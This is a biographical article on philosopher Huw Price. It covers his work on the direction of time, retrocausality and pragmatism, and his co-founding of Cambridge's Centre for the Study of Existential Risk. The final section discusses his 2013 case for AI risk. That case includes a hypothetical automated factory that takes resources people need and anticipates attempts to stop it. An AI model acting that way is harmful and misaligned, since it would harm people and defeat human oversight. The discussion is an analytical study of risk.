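# Huw Price: philosopher of time and co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

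## Education and academic posts, from Canberra to Cambridge

Huw Price (born 1953) is an Australian philosopher who works on the direction of time, quantum theory and pragmatism, which explains a concept by what people use it for. He is part of the history of AI risk because in 2012, as a professor at Cambridge, he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who helped set up Skype. The founders used "existential risk" to mean a catastrophic risk to the human species from human technology, such as an AI system that its makers can no longer control.

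### From astronomy to philosophy

Price came to Australia from England at the age of 13. As a boy he wanted to be an astronomer, and according to Catherine Legg's encyclopedia entry, *Huw Price*, he still did when he began his degree at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He enrolled in 1971 to study the mathematics and physics he thought he would need, and added philosophy. He told Richard Marshall in the interview *Without Mirrors* that his attraction to philosophy had been a surprise. He had wanted to drop physics and concentrate on pure mathematics, but he needed another major to do that, so he took more philosophy courses.

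He graduated with first-class honours in pure mathematics in 1974, when he also won the University Medal, and in philosophy in 1975. These dates and those of the posts below come from his curriculum vitae of February 2022, the University of Bonn's *Huw Price*. Other accounts sometimes differ by a year or more.

During his honours year in philosophy, Price met Hugh Mellor, a Cambridge philosopher who was visiting ANU. *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription* records a conversation from early 2012, when Crane and Price were both professors at Cambridge. In it, Price recalled that he had still been "more or less set" on pure mathematics, and that some encouraging remarks from Mellor convinced him to do more philosophy.

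Before making the switch, Price spent 1976–77 on an MSc in mathematics at Oxford, where he attended Roger Penrose's lectures. Penrose's account of the early universe later became one of the starting points for Price's work on the arrow of time, meaning any way in which physical processes look different towards the future than towards the past. In the autumn of 1977 he moved to Darwin College, Cambridge, for a PhD under Mellor, which he completed in 1981 with a thesis on whether people who talk about probability are stating facts. He also heard Martin Rees lecture in those years, according to *A Fair Go*, a University of Cambridge profile from the time of his retirement.

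Price told Crane that both of his main lines of research go back to Mellor. He chose probability for his thesis because Mellor had written on it, and that work led to an interest in truth and pragmatism. Mellor was also thinking about time in the 1970s, for what became his book *Real Time*, and this started Price's interest in time and the philosophy of physics, although his own approach turned out rather differently. Price's early publications support this account, which he gave when he was new to a chair Mellor had once held and had reason to be complimentary. By 1984, within three years of his doctorate, he had published "Mellor, chance and the single case" and "The philosophy and physics of affecting the past".

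### Fellowships, Sydney and Edinburgh

Price spent most of the 1980s on research fellowships, at ANU from 1981 to 1983, at the University of New South Wales from 1985 to 1987 and then at ANU again. He told Crane that he moved from probability to causation and decision theory, the study of rational choice, through the philosopher Peter Menzies, an important acquaintance of that decade. He came to favour an account of causation based on agency, in which a cause is roughly something that an agent could use as a means to bring about its effect. The idea had earlier links to Cambridge, through the late work of Frank Ramsey and then philosophers such as G. H. von Wright, and Price would emphasise this connection when he returned there.

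In 1989 he joined the University of Sydney as a lecturer. He was a reader by 1995, and in 1997 the university gave him a personal chair as Professor of Natural Metaphysics, though he later told Marshall "I'm not a metaphysician". His best-known book, *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point*, came out in 1996. His curriculum vitae lists only one earlier grant for work on the subject, A$19,000 in 1993 for a project called "The Physics of Time-Asymmetry".

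The book had readers outside philosophy departments, some of them in Cambridge. Rees reviewed it in *The Times* and called Price "a philosopher with a real grasp of fundamental physics". Jeremy Butterfield and Michael Redhead, who ran a research group in the philosophy of physics at Cambridge, held a reading group on it, and Price went there in the late 1990s to talk to some of its members. So he already had contacts among Cambridge's physicists and philosophers of physics when he moved there more than a decade later.

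Edinburgh appointed him Professor of Logic and Metaphysics in 2001. He held that chair for only two years because a new Australian scheme let him return to Sydney on unusually good terms.

### The Federation Fellowships and the Centre for Time

The Federation Fellowship was a five-year research post at professorial level. The Australian government created the scheme in 2001 to keep leading researchers in the country and attract others from abroad. It made the awards on the advice of the Australian Research Council (ARC), which assesses applications for research grants. Prime Minister John Howard (2001) announced the first 14 fellows that September in *New Fellowships Back Australia's Research Ability and Bring Top Researchers Home*. Six were returning from positions overseas and eight were already in Australia. Each would receive A$225,000 a year, making this the richest publicly funded research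 fellowship Australia had ever offered. The government planned up to 125 awards over five years.

In the third round of Federation Fellowships, host institutions also undertook to at least match the fellow's salary, according to News & Views' *2004 Federation Fellows Announced* (2004). If Sydney did the same in the first round, that would help explain how one philosopher's fellowship could support a research centre.

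Price was the only philosopher among the 14. Howard singled out telecommunications, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which the new fellows might be of economic value to the country. Price's curriculum vitae lists the value of this first fellowship, which ran from 2002 to 2007, as A$1.25 million. The salary Howard announced comes to A$1.125 million over five years, but the government indexed it, which may account for part of the difference.

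In 2007 Price won a second Federation Fellowship, worth A$1.5 million, which ran until 2012. UNSW (2007) counted 20 recipients in that round, and *Sydney's Price Wins Second Australian Federation Fellowship* (2007), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, noted that Price appeared to be the only philosopher among them. By 2009 the Australian Research Council had replaced the scheme with the Australian Laureate Fellowships (Australian Research Council, 2025).

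The Centre for Time began with the first fellowship. Price set it up at Sydney in 2002 and directed it for ten years, and from 2003 he was also Challis Professor of Philosophy. The centre's premise, as now stated in the University of Sydney's *Centre for Time*, is that some puzzles about time are hard because nobody is sure which discipline should investigate them. Some aspects of time belong to physics, but physicists disagree about which features of the everyday picture, in which time seems to pass and the future seems open, a physical theory should include. The centre's members therefore try to work out which questions belong to which discipline, and look for places where specialists in one field are stuck because they lack something another field could supply.

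When Price was there, the Sydney centre covered both sides of his work. *Professor Huw Price*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy from around the time of his move, lists the Sydney centre's subjects as the philosophy and foundations of physics, the metaphysics of time, and the "pragmatic foundations of language and thought". Sydney's current list of strengths still includes the physics and the metaphysics, but has the psychology of how people experience time instead of language and thought.

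Several of Price's closest colleagues were philosophers of physics. Guido Bacciagaluppi came from Paris in 2006 as a Senior Research Fellow. Price held an ARC grant of A$750,000 with Bacciagaluppi and Jenann Ismael for "Time and Perspective in the Quantum World" (2005–09). He held another, of A$208,000, with Bacciagaluppi and Max Schlosshauer for work on time-asymmetry and David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics (2008–10). These grants and the two fellowships came to about A$3.7 million in ARC funding over ten years.

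Much of that decade's output concerned retrocausality, the hypothesis that a later event, such as a choice of measurement, can influence an earlier one. Price published "Toy models for retrocausality" in 2008. That year he, Bacciagaluppi and David Miller also edited a journal issue on approaches to quantum mechanics that treat the two directions of time alike.

Sydney was also hiring in neighbouring fields. Leiter Reports' *Bacciagaluppi from Paris to Sydney* (2006) described the university as Australia's leading centre for the philosophy of science, with Price, Mark Colyvan, Paul Griffiths and others. That year Colyvan and his colleagues were founding the Sydney Centre for the Foundations of Science, which was broader than the Centre for Time and absorbed it in 2010.

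The largest single grant arrived as Price was leaving. In November 2011 the Sydney Centre for the Foundations of Science announced in *SCFS funding success* (2011) that the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity, had awarded a little over US$1.5 million over three years to Price, Kristie Miller, Dean Rickles and the psychologist Alex Holcombe. The grant funded "New Agendas for the Study of Time: Connecting the Disciplines", a project with four research posts, small grants, and conferences in Sydney, Cambridge and Cape Town. Two of the posts were in philosophy, one in the history and philosophy of science and one in psychology, according to an advertisement carried by the Australasian Association of Philosophy in early 2012.

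The centre continued after Price, its founder, left, and Miller, Rickles and Holcombe still work there. He had spent ten years raising money for research that no single department would have taken on, and he soon used that experience in Cambridge.

### The Bertrand Russell chair

Cambridge established its Professorship of Philosophy in 1896. Daily Nous' *Bird from KCL to Cambridge’s Russell Professorship* (2020) lists G. E. Moore, Ludwig Wittgenstein, von Wright, Elizabeth Anscombe, Mellor (1986 to 1999) and Simon Blackburn (2001 to 2011) among the holders of the post, which Bertrand Russell never held.

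The chair that Price later held was named after Bertrand Russell when it was endowed. In the Faculty's newsletter, *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2010), Blackburn reported that nearly a hundred donors had brought an appeal for £2 million close to its target, and that the post would now be safe from cuts. He wrote that the Faculty chose Russell for his intellectual eminence and his visibility as a public face of philosophy. Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices* (2010) lists two large sums, £1 million from Trinity College and £400,000 from a bequest to the university's American fundraising body. Mellor, who had supervised Price, worked on the appeal with his colleague Jane Heal, and both gave generously to it.

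Cambridge offered him the Bertrand Russell Professorship of Philosophy in December 2010, and Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2011) recorded his election with effect from 1 October 2011. The post came with a professorial fellowship at Trinity, where Martin Rees was then Master.

Price held the Cambridge professorship from 2011 to 2020, but some biographical notes, such as Pearls and Irritations' *Huw Price* (2024), date the move to 2012. This is because, as Leiter Reports' *Price from Sydney to Cambridge* (2011) explained when he accepted the post, he would work full time in Cambridge only from autumn 2012, after finishing his commitments in Sydney. He kept the Challis chair until September 2012. He met Tallinn at a conference in Copenhagen in September 2011, on his way to take up the Cambridge post.

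He told Crane that his first plans for Cambridge philosophy were about connecting people. He thought the university had great strength in the philosophy of science, but that it was scattered across the Faculty, the separate Department of History and Philosophy of Science, the colleges and the science departments. With Butterfield and the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, he was setting up a network called CAMPOS to make that strength visible.

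He was also organising a workshop for May 2012 on what he called Cambridge pragmatism. He claimed that Ramsey, Anscombe and Mellor each explained a notion, on some topic, by its practical role in the lives of creatures like us. They would not all have accepted the label, and Price said he was unsure whether Mellor would. One of his examples was Mellor's treatment of tense, which explained why people naturally speak of past, present and future without making tense a basic feature of reality. Price and Cheryl Misak later edited a volume on British pragmatism, *The Practical Turn*, published in 2017.

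Price gave his inaugural lecture, "Where would we be without counterfactuals?", on 1 November 2012 and built it around a famous lecture by Russell on causation. According to a 2020 University of Cambridge profile, he admired Russell most for his work for nuclear disarmament. By the time of the lecture, Price was busy with a similar campaign himself.

The Australian Academy of the Humanities elected Price a Fellow in 1994, and he was president of the Australasian Association of Philosophy in 1998–99. The British Academy elected him a Fellow in 2012 and made Rees an Honorary Fellow in the same round, according to Cambridge Network's *Three Cambridge academics elected as Fellows of The British Academy*.

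Price retired from the chair in 2020. Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science and medicine then at King's College London, succeeded him on 1 October and was Chair of the Faculty of Philosophy in December 2025. According to the retirement profile, Price's one regret about his tenure was that CSER and a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, had drawn him away from the Faculty and from the subject at the core of his life's work.

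## Price's philosophy: the direction of time and the uses of language

In his work on both physics and language, Price suspects that people mistake features of their own point of view for features of the world. He applied this suspicion to the difference between past and future in physics and to probability, causation and truth in the philosophy of language, and eventually extended it to everything people talk about.

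### The view from outside time

*Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996) takes its title from Archimedes' boast that he could move the Earth if he had somewhere else to stand. Price wanted a place to stand outside time, which he called the "view from nowhen". People remember the past and act for the sake of the future, so they find it natural to explain later events by earlier ones. Price argued that anyone trying to explain the arrow of time has to put this habit aside. He usually tested an argument about one direction of time by applying it to the other. If the reversed argument looks absurd, the original relied on an asymmetry that nobody had defended.

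The book's main case is entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Milk mixes into coffee and never separates again. Ludwig Boltzmann explained this statistically. Molecules can be mixed in far more ways than they can be separated, so an ordered system will almost certainly become less ordered. In the 1870s his colleague Josef Loschmidt objected that the laws governing molecules work equally well in both directions of time, so the same statistics imply that entropy was also higher in the past.

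Price and the physicist Ken Wharton (2024), in *A Mechanism for Entanglement?*, illustrate the problem with a torn scrap of paper bearing part of a line from *Hamlet*. The next scrap will probably be gibberish if the first blew out of a laboratory full of typing monkeys, but more *Hamlet* if it blew out of a library. On Loschmidt's reasoning, all the order in the world is a fluke, like the monkeys' line. The usual way out is to suppose that the universe began with extremely low entropy, which philosophers call the Past Hypothesis. This beginning corresponds to the library. Roger Penrose calculated that such a beginning takes up only 1 part in 10^(10^123) of the range of possible states.

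Price concluded that physicists had often tried to explain why entropy rises, when the real puzzle is why it was ever so low. Given a low-entropy start, rising entropy is statistically expected. He thought that several leading cosmologists had applied a double standard to the question of the low-entropy start. Gravity pulls matter into clumps, so a universe with evenly spread matter has very low entropy and one full of black holes has very high entropy. Cosmologists offered reasons why the universe would naturally start out smooth. But if the laws are the same in both directions of time, those reasons should apply equally to the end of a universe that collapsed again, and entropy would have to fall as the end approached. Most cosmologists rejected that conclusion because a collapsing universe would naturally be clumpy. By the same reasoning, a clumpy beginning would be natural too, so the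 smooth one is still unexplained.

Price made this complaint against Stephen Hawking in *Nature* in 1989, and extended it in the book to others, including those who relied on inflation, a brief burst of very rapid early expansion. He argued that cosmologists could not get an asymmetric conclusion from symmetric premises. They could accept low entropy at both the beginning and the end of the universe, as the astronomer Thomas Gold had suggested, or openly add something asymmetric, as Penrose did with a proposed law about the beginning. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes a final collapse look unlikely, but Price was arguing about what a theory implies if there is a collapse, not predicting that entropy will one day fall.

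The philosopher Craig Callender has objected that the first state of the universe may be a basic fact with no explanation. That position is consistent, but it seems harder to accept when applied to the universe's final state. If cosmologists learned that all matter would spread out almost perfectly evenly in the last moments of time, few would be content to leave that unexplained.

### A photon between two polarisers

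In the later part of the book, Price argued that a similar unexamined asymmetry lies behind the best-known puzzle in quantum mechanics. Physicists can entangle two particles, so that measurements on them give related results however far apart they are. *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2024), by Price and Wharton, gives an example in which two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each measure the spin of one particle at one of three angles, 120 degrees apart. They always get the same result when they choose the same angle, but only 25% of the time when they choose different angles.

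Suppose each particle left the source with a fixed result for each of the three angles. Only two results are possible, so at least two of the three must be the same, and results at different angles would agree at least a third of the time on average. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no theory of this general kind can match the quantum predictions, which many experiments have since confirmed. Alice's choice of angle therefore seems to affect Bob's result at a distance, and faster than light.

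Price questioned another assumption of Bell's proof, that the particles' earlier properties do not depend on the angles Alice and Bob will choose later. Without this assumption, Alice's choice could affect the pair at their common source, in her past, and so affect Bob's result without anything travelling faster than light. The French physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard had proposed a zigzag of this kind in the 1950s. Price thought that time symmetry supported the idea, but critics replied that classical physics is also time-symmetric and has no apparent retrocausality.

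In *Does Time-Symmetry Imply Retrocausality?* (2011; journal publication 2012), Price set out to show where the quantum case differs. He imagined light passing through two polarising cubes in turn. Each cube has two channels on its outer side, and how the light divides between them depends on the angle between the cube's setting and the light's polarisation (the direction in which it vibrates). Lena sets the angle of the left cube, where the light enters, and Rena sets the angle of the right cube, where it leaves.

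The first case is ordinary light, with a demon controlling the two beams that enter Lena's cube. Whatever angle Lena picks, the demon can adjust the beams to combine into light of any polarisation he likes, so her choice alone determines nothing about the light between the cubes. At the other end, nature controls the two beams leaving Rena's cube, as the demon controls those entering Lena's. If Rena picks a different angle, the brightness of the outgoing beams changes, and the light between the cubes can stay the same. This is why classical physics can be time-symmetric without retrocausality.

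If a single photon must enter by one channel or the other, the demon has only two options. When Lena sets her cube at 20 degrees, he can only choose whether the photon emerges polarised at 20 or 110 degrees. So Lena has some control over the photon whatever he does.

The same holds in reverse for Rena. The photon must leave her cube by one of two channels, so there are again only two possible outcomes. If she sets the cube at 50 degrees, the photon must already have had a property corresponding to 50 or 140 degrees before it arrived. Had she chosen 60 degrees, that property would have corresponded to 60 or 150. Her choice makes a difference to the photon's past, although she cannot control which of the two values the property had.

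Price needed three assumptions to get there:

- **Realism:** the photon's polarisation between the cubes is a real property.
- **Time symmetry:** if a process is possible, so is its reverse, and this applies to the underlying properties as well as to the measurements. The photon must therefore have a property related to Rena's cube in the way its polarisation is related to Lena's.
- **Discreteness:** the photon leaves by one channel or the other, and nothing else at the output can vary to absorb a change in Rena's setting.

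Physicists can reject any of these assumptions. Instrumentalists, who treat quantum mechanics as a tool for predicting measurements, reject realism. The textbook theory is not time-symmetric, because a measurement changes the photon's state afterwards but not before. The many-worlds interpretation and David Bohm's theory are incompatible with discreteness, because both include a real wave that continues after the measurement and can absorb the effect of Rena's choice, as the beams did in the classical case. Price therefore claimed only that realists who believe in definite outcomes and no surviving wave have to choose between time symmetry and one-way causation, not that any time-symmetric quantum world must contain retrocausality. He added that Bohm's followers escape the argument, but that this gives them no reason to think their own theory is free of retrocausality.

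Matthew Leifer and Matthew Pusey strengthened the argument in 2017. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics*, they showed that it works even if the polarisation itself is not real, as long as some state of the system carries all the correlation between how an experimenter prepares the system and what a later measurement finds.

### Entanglement as collider bias

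Since 2021 Price and Wharton have developed a different account of entanglement, which they explained for general readers in *Why Entanglement?* (2023). Their account starts from collider bias, a familiar source of error in statistics.

If someone tosses two fair coins many times and keeps only the tosses with at least one head, three equally likely results remain: two heads, heads then tails, and tails then heads. In this sample, the chance that the first coin landed heads is 1/2 if the second landed heads, but 1 if the second landed tails, because double tails have been removed. Among all the tosses, the chance was 1/2 in both cases. The coins did not influence each other. Both influenced which tosses were kept, and looking only at those tosses creates the correlation.

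A correlation of this kind doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a toss gives heads on the first coin and tails on the second. If the first had landed tails, the second would still have landed tails, and the toss would have been discarded because it had no heads. But if something guaranteed in advance that every toss would include a head, then had the first coin landed tails, the second would have had to land heads. Anyone who could control the first coin would then have some control over the second, although nothing passes directly between them. Price and Wharton call this "connection across a constrained collider".

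People cannot normally fix a later effect in this way, though two physicists have proposed that something similar happens inside black holes. But people fix earlier conditions all the time, for example when they prepare a pair of particles. In Alice and Bob's experiment, a second way of preparing the pair gives the opposite figures. The results never agree when the angles are the same, and they agree 75% of the time when the angles differ. If the experimenter mixes the two preparations at random in equal numbers, the results agree half the time whatever the angles, so the correlation vanishes. It returns when the experimenter chooses one preparation, and this choice works like the guarantee of at least one head.

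The comparison is incomplete, because the coins affect whether a toss stays in the sample, while Alice and Bob do not seem to affect the preparation of their particles. Price and Wharton at first dealt with this difference by assuming retrocausality. By March 2024 they no longer made this a separate assumption. They asked readers to imagine a world without the low-entropy past, where nobody has special control over how experiments begin. There, a change in Alice's angle could show up as a change in the initial state. In the real world the experimenter has fixed that state, so the change has to show up in Bob's results.

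Their best evidence comes from a more complicated experiment that starts with two separate entangled pairs. One particle from each pair goes to a joint measurement with four possible results, and the other two go to Alice and Bob. Alice's and Bob's results show no Bell correlations across all runs, but the correlations appear when physicists sort the runs by the joint measurement's result. Several other authors, including Price's former Sydney colleague Guido Bacciagaluppi, have noted that this can be collider bias if the joint measurement happens last. Price and Wharton's own, more speculative step is to extend the explanation to ordinary pairs.

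### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to retrocausality is a philosophical one: if a later event causes an earlier one, someone could observe the earlier event and then prevent its cause. Michael Dummett pointed out in 1964 that this objection works only if people can find out about the earlier event independently of what they intend to do. Price used this loophole for the quantum case, since measuring the photon between the cubes to see what Rena will do would disturb the photon.

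A more practical complaint is that too little of the physics has been worked out. Price's 2008 toy model shows how backward influence might arise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its similarity to quantum mechanics as limited. Roderick Sutherland's retrocausal version of Bohm's theory reproduces the standard predictions, although a critic has called one of its assumptions ad hoc. Wharton's models still leave open how to deal with many particles.

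Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens raised an influential technical objection. Alice cannot use her choice of angle to send Bob a message, because his results taken alone look the same whatever she does. If her choice does influence his results, the influences must balance exactly to leave no trace. Wood and Spekkens showed that a range of causal explanations of the Bell correlations, including retrocausal ones, all need this kind of fine-tuning. Evans (2015), in *Quantum causal models, faithfulness and retrocausality*, replied that the balance might be stable, in which case it limits retrocausal theories without ruling them out. In a workshop forum that year, Wharton, in *Reply To*, took the objection seriously, partly because no model with the right probabilities yet existed to set against it.

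Price and Wharton later argued that their selection account needs a less problematic kind of fine-tuning, because it relies on the special low-entropy past, which physics requires anyway. But they conceded that they still had to explain why nobody can use the connection to send signals. Price also addressed a related objection in *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024). In the standard description of the experiment with two pairs, each measurement by Alice or Bob instantly changes a distant partner particle, so action at a distance remains within each pair. Price accepted this, but hoped that the same account would eventually remove that action at a distance.

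The recent papers claim less about causes. In *Taming Entanglement* (2025), Price and Wharton separate the question of how such correlations can exist at all from that of what mechanism produces them, and they leave open why entanglement seems confined to the quantum world. They also anticipate the complaint that the idea is too simple to be informative. An example in Price's *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) shows why someone might think so. A factory makes either normal coins or coins with the same face on both sides, and two inspectors each look at one side. Over many shifts their records show no correlation, but within any one shift the records are perfectly correlated. Choosing the factory's setting selects a correlated set of coins, but the manufacturing process also explains the correlation in the ordinary way.

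So attributing a correlation to selection does not rule out an ordinary cause. Price replies that in the quantum case there are independent reasons to doubt the ordinary causes. Bell's theorem counts against a shared cause in the past and relativity against direct influence, so selection is a familiar third option.

*Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (Price, October 2026), the latest version of the proposal, no longer requires the initial state to be an effect of anything. The state need only be a variable that produces a correlation when someone holds it fixed. This change makes the proposal easier to defend, but the proposal now explains less. Price takes the wider pattern of quantum correlations for granted, offers no mechanism for it, and assumes that the possible initial states would be equally likely if nobody controlled them.

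### From probability to truth

The idea that a later choice can influence an earlier event raises the question of what "influence" means. On the agency view of causation that Price developed with Peter Menzies, people think of causes as coming before effects because they generally know more about the past than the future and deliberate about what to do next. The direction of causation therefore depends partly on the agent's point of view. In 2011 Price accepted that this might make "retrocausality" a poor name for a link between a photon's properties and a later setting, but he didn't think it was a reason to deny that the link exists.

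He had first applied this approach to probability, in his 1981 PhD thesis on single cases, such as the chance that one particular atom will decay today. A frequency belongs to a large number of atoms, so it is hard to say what fact about this one atom the chance could be. Price instead asked what people are doing when they call something probable. On this view, they are expressing a degree of confidence, which guides their bets and precautions, rather than describing a special kind of fact.

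That answer depends on a contrast between stating facts and doing something else with words. In *Facts and the Function of Truth* (1988), Price argued that philosophers had no satisfactory way of drawing it. Instead of looking for a better test, he asked why people treat so many of their statements as true or false in the first place. This is the general move in his pragmatism, from "What is X?" to "What use is the concept of X?" (He would later give the same kind of answer about machine intelligence.)

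Truth is his main example. A traditional answer to "What is truth?" is that a true statement corresponds to the facts. Price asked instead what speakers would lose without the concept of truth. In a 2003 article, "Truth as Convenient Friction", he imagined people who voice all their opinions as if they were tastes in food. If one thinks the river is safe to cross and another thinks it is not, neither sees a reason to argue. They can still criticise each other for insincerity or poor evidence, but they lack the idea that when two people disagree, at least one is wrong. That idea makes disagreement uncomfortable and pushes speakers to resolve it. Price thought that communities do better when their members compare reasons and correct each other.

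His later work applied this method to philosophy's relationship with science. Many philosophers who respect science think that the world contains only what science studies, a view Price called object naturalism. They then struggle to find a place in that world for moral values, numbers or meanings. Price instead recommended subject naturalism, which begins with scientific findings about human beings as users of language and tries to explain why we came to talk about values or numbers. The idea that those words stand for something is a further claim about language, and Price doubted that science would support it.

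Philosophers known as expressivists had already made a similar claim about ethics, that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude rather than describing a moral fact. Price's global expressivism extends this approach to all language, including that of science. He defended it in *Naturalism Without Mirrors* (2011) and *Expressivism, Pragmatism and Representationalism* (2013).

Simon Blackburn, an expressivist about ethics who held the Cambridge chair before Price, objected in the 2013 book that this goes too far. He argued that we can explain why people talk about right and wrong by describing their needs and attitudes, without mentioning any moral facts, but that we have to mention cups to explain why people talk about cups, because people see them, pick them up and drink from them. For words like "cup", he argued, the ordinary idea that language represents the world seems correct.

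Price answered by distinguishing two things philosophers call representation. A fuel gauge represents the level in the tank because its reading varies with the level, and some human language tracks its surroundings in a similar way. But a statement can also count as a representation because of its role in reasoning, where people assert it, deny it, and draw conclusions from it. Moral and mathematical statements have this role as fully as statements about cups do. Price accepted that talk about cups also tracks cups, but denied that tracking gives statements in general their content. This concedes a good deal to Blackburn, since it restores a difference between ordinary descriptions and moral talk. Price's view remains global because he still explains every kind of statement by its use, which for some kinds includes tracking things.

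## Meeting Jaan Tallinn and founding two Cambridge centres

Price's involvement with AI risk began in Copenhagen in September 2011, when he and Jaan Tallinn shared a taxi to a conference dinner. Price asked Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the danger from AI, as Price told the journalist Sophie Hebden for *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015).

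In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for *The New York Times*, Price wrote that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Two months earlier, Price had told the University of Cambridge's press office that Tallinn thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than either disease, but only in his pessimistic moments. Price didn't report how Tallinn had arrived at the estimate.

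Price already knew the idea of an "intelligence explosion", proposed in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested that a machine able to improve its own design might soon far surpass humans. But before Tallinn, he had never met anyone who found the idea so pressing, let alone someone with a successful career in software. By his own account, Price was impressed as much by who Tallinn was and his commitment to doing something as by any argument. He would soon try to use other people's standing to impress others in the same way.

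In Cambridge, Price already knew Martin Rees, who had warned about technological catastrophes in *Our Final Century* (2003) and worried most about biotechnology. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up a centre.

### Cambridge's name as a counterweight

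Price dates the planning to spring 2012. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he recalled telling Rees that people thought some of the subjects they wanted to study were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their reputation.

So the founders decided to use the standing of Cambridge and of their supporters as a counterweight. They wanted respectable researchers to look at the whole range of risks, without assuming that every neglected one was real, and work out which needed attention and which they could safely ignore. They concentrated on technology because they thought that scientists had studied asteroids and volcanoes comparatively well, and that these natural dangers were probably smaller.

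The centre's website went online in June 2012. Price told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with highly respected people to counter any impression of flakiness. By the following summer, Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined it, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which worked on similar risks.

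The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk launched publicly in November 2012. In the university's announcement, Price asked readers to consider gorillas, which are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit people, not because anyone is hostile to them. Many journalists wrote about a robot war instead. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture of the Terminator, but later quoted Price's actual worry about machines that "are not malicious" but whose interests don't include ours.

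Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, collected similar headlines for the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He argued that people often dismiss an idea as silly because of its surface features, including the other ideas they associate with it, and that pictures of red-eyed robots encourage this. He added that journalists like extreme contrasts, and that "staid old Cambridge" investigating wild future threats made a good story. If he was right, Cambridge's reputation helped to make the subject seem funny, although Price had hoped it would lead people to take the subject seriously.

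By April 2015 Price thought the plan was working. He told Hebden that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". CSER's contribution is hard to measure, because that January the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, had held a major conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research. Prestige can draw attention to a mistaken warning as easily as to a correct one, so the founders' plan depended on researchers being willing to dismiss some of the risks after studying them.

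### The argument of January 2013

Price explained his own concern in the *New York Times* essay. He claimed no great expertise in AI, and added that even experts do little better than chance in many areas. He hadn't seen a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. But he thought humans were nearing the point at which intelligence "escapes the constraints of biology", and he knew of no compelling grounds for confidence that they would come through in reasonable shape.

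He started from the idea that the level and shape of human intelligence are contingent. Evolution had to produce a brain that would fit through a birth canal, run on limited energy and develop by small steps from what existed before. An engineer would face different limits, so there is no reason to think that human intelligence is the highest possible.

Price next argued that this intelligence, though accidental, is essential to us. He compared it to a peak like Mount Fuji, on which humans have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height explains why they dominate other species, and its shape is bound up with their sense of what it is to be human. Finally, he argued that technology is likely to bypass the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that do what brains do, much faster and better. If so, intelligence, the one thing that has stayed fixed throughout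 human history, will start to change, and past experience will be a poor guide to what happens next.

Most of the objections he considered were to the last proposition. One was that AI had never lived up to its publicity. Price gave two replies, which he called a blow to the head and a blow from below. The first was that the brain already does the job with ordinary matter, so anyone who understood how it works would know, at least in principle, how to do the same thing artificially. The second challenged critics to say how far machines could get, whether to the level of a fish or an early mammal, and then to name the next thing biology does that no machine could ever do. Price had no idea what that could be.

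This is a good reply to people who think machine intelligence is impossible, but a much weaker one to people who think it is centuries away. Birds proved that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Price accepted that working out how the brain does it might be beyond us for the foreseeable future. His challenge also assumes that AI will gain abilities in the same order as evolution produced them. In 2013 computers had been beating the best chess players for years, but no robot could get around a kitchen as well as a mouse. A critic could have used that evidence to set the limit for machines quite low, but it only showed what engineers had managed so far, and Price was asking what they could never manage.

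In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. In 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. After results like these, AI's record is no longer a reason to ignore the risk.

Other critics held that minds and computers differ in kind. Price was willing to suppose that they do, and that no computer will ever write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. He asked why a machine would need those abilities to control the planet more effectively than we do. His example was an automated furniture factory with a simple goal, which calculates that it could make far more furniture by taking over resources that people need to survive.

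The reply works against someone who thinks machines lack something like consciousness or taste, but not against someone who thinks they lack general understanding. The factory in the example would need plenty of understanding to plan, acquire resources and anticipate people's attempts to stop it. People who worry about such machines call them "dumb optimizers", but only the goal is dumb, and the example assumes the abilities that this critic doubts a machine could have.

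A third complaint was that the claim is unclear because nobody knows exactly what intelligence is. Price answered as he had about truth, by asking what intelligence does instead of what it is. Humans stand out by controlling their environment much better than any other species, so the question is whether machines might do this better still. He thought it would be hard to object to the word "control", since machines already control some things, such as cars.

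That shows the question is meaningful, but "control" can mean very different things. A driverless car controls its steering on roads that people have built for it, which is much less than controlling the environment as a species does. Human control is also collective. By Price's account, our brains have hardly changed for many thousands of years while our power over nature has grown enormously, so much of that growth must come from accumulated knowledge and institutions. He mentioned cultural inheritance only in brackets. A machine cleverer than any one person might still be much less powerful than eight billion people with their laboratories and governments, unless it could use the same accumulated knowledge or many copies of it could work together.

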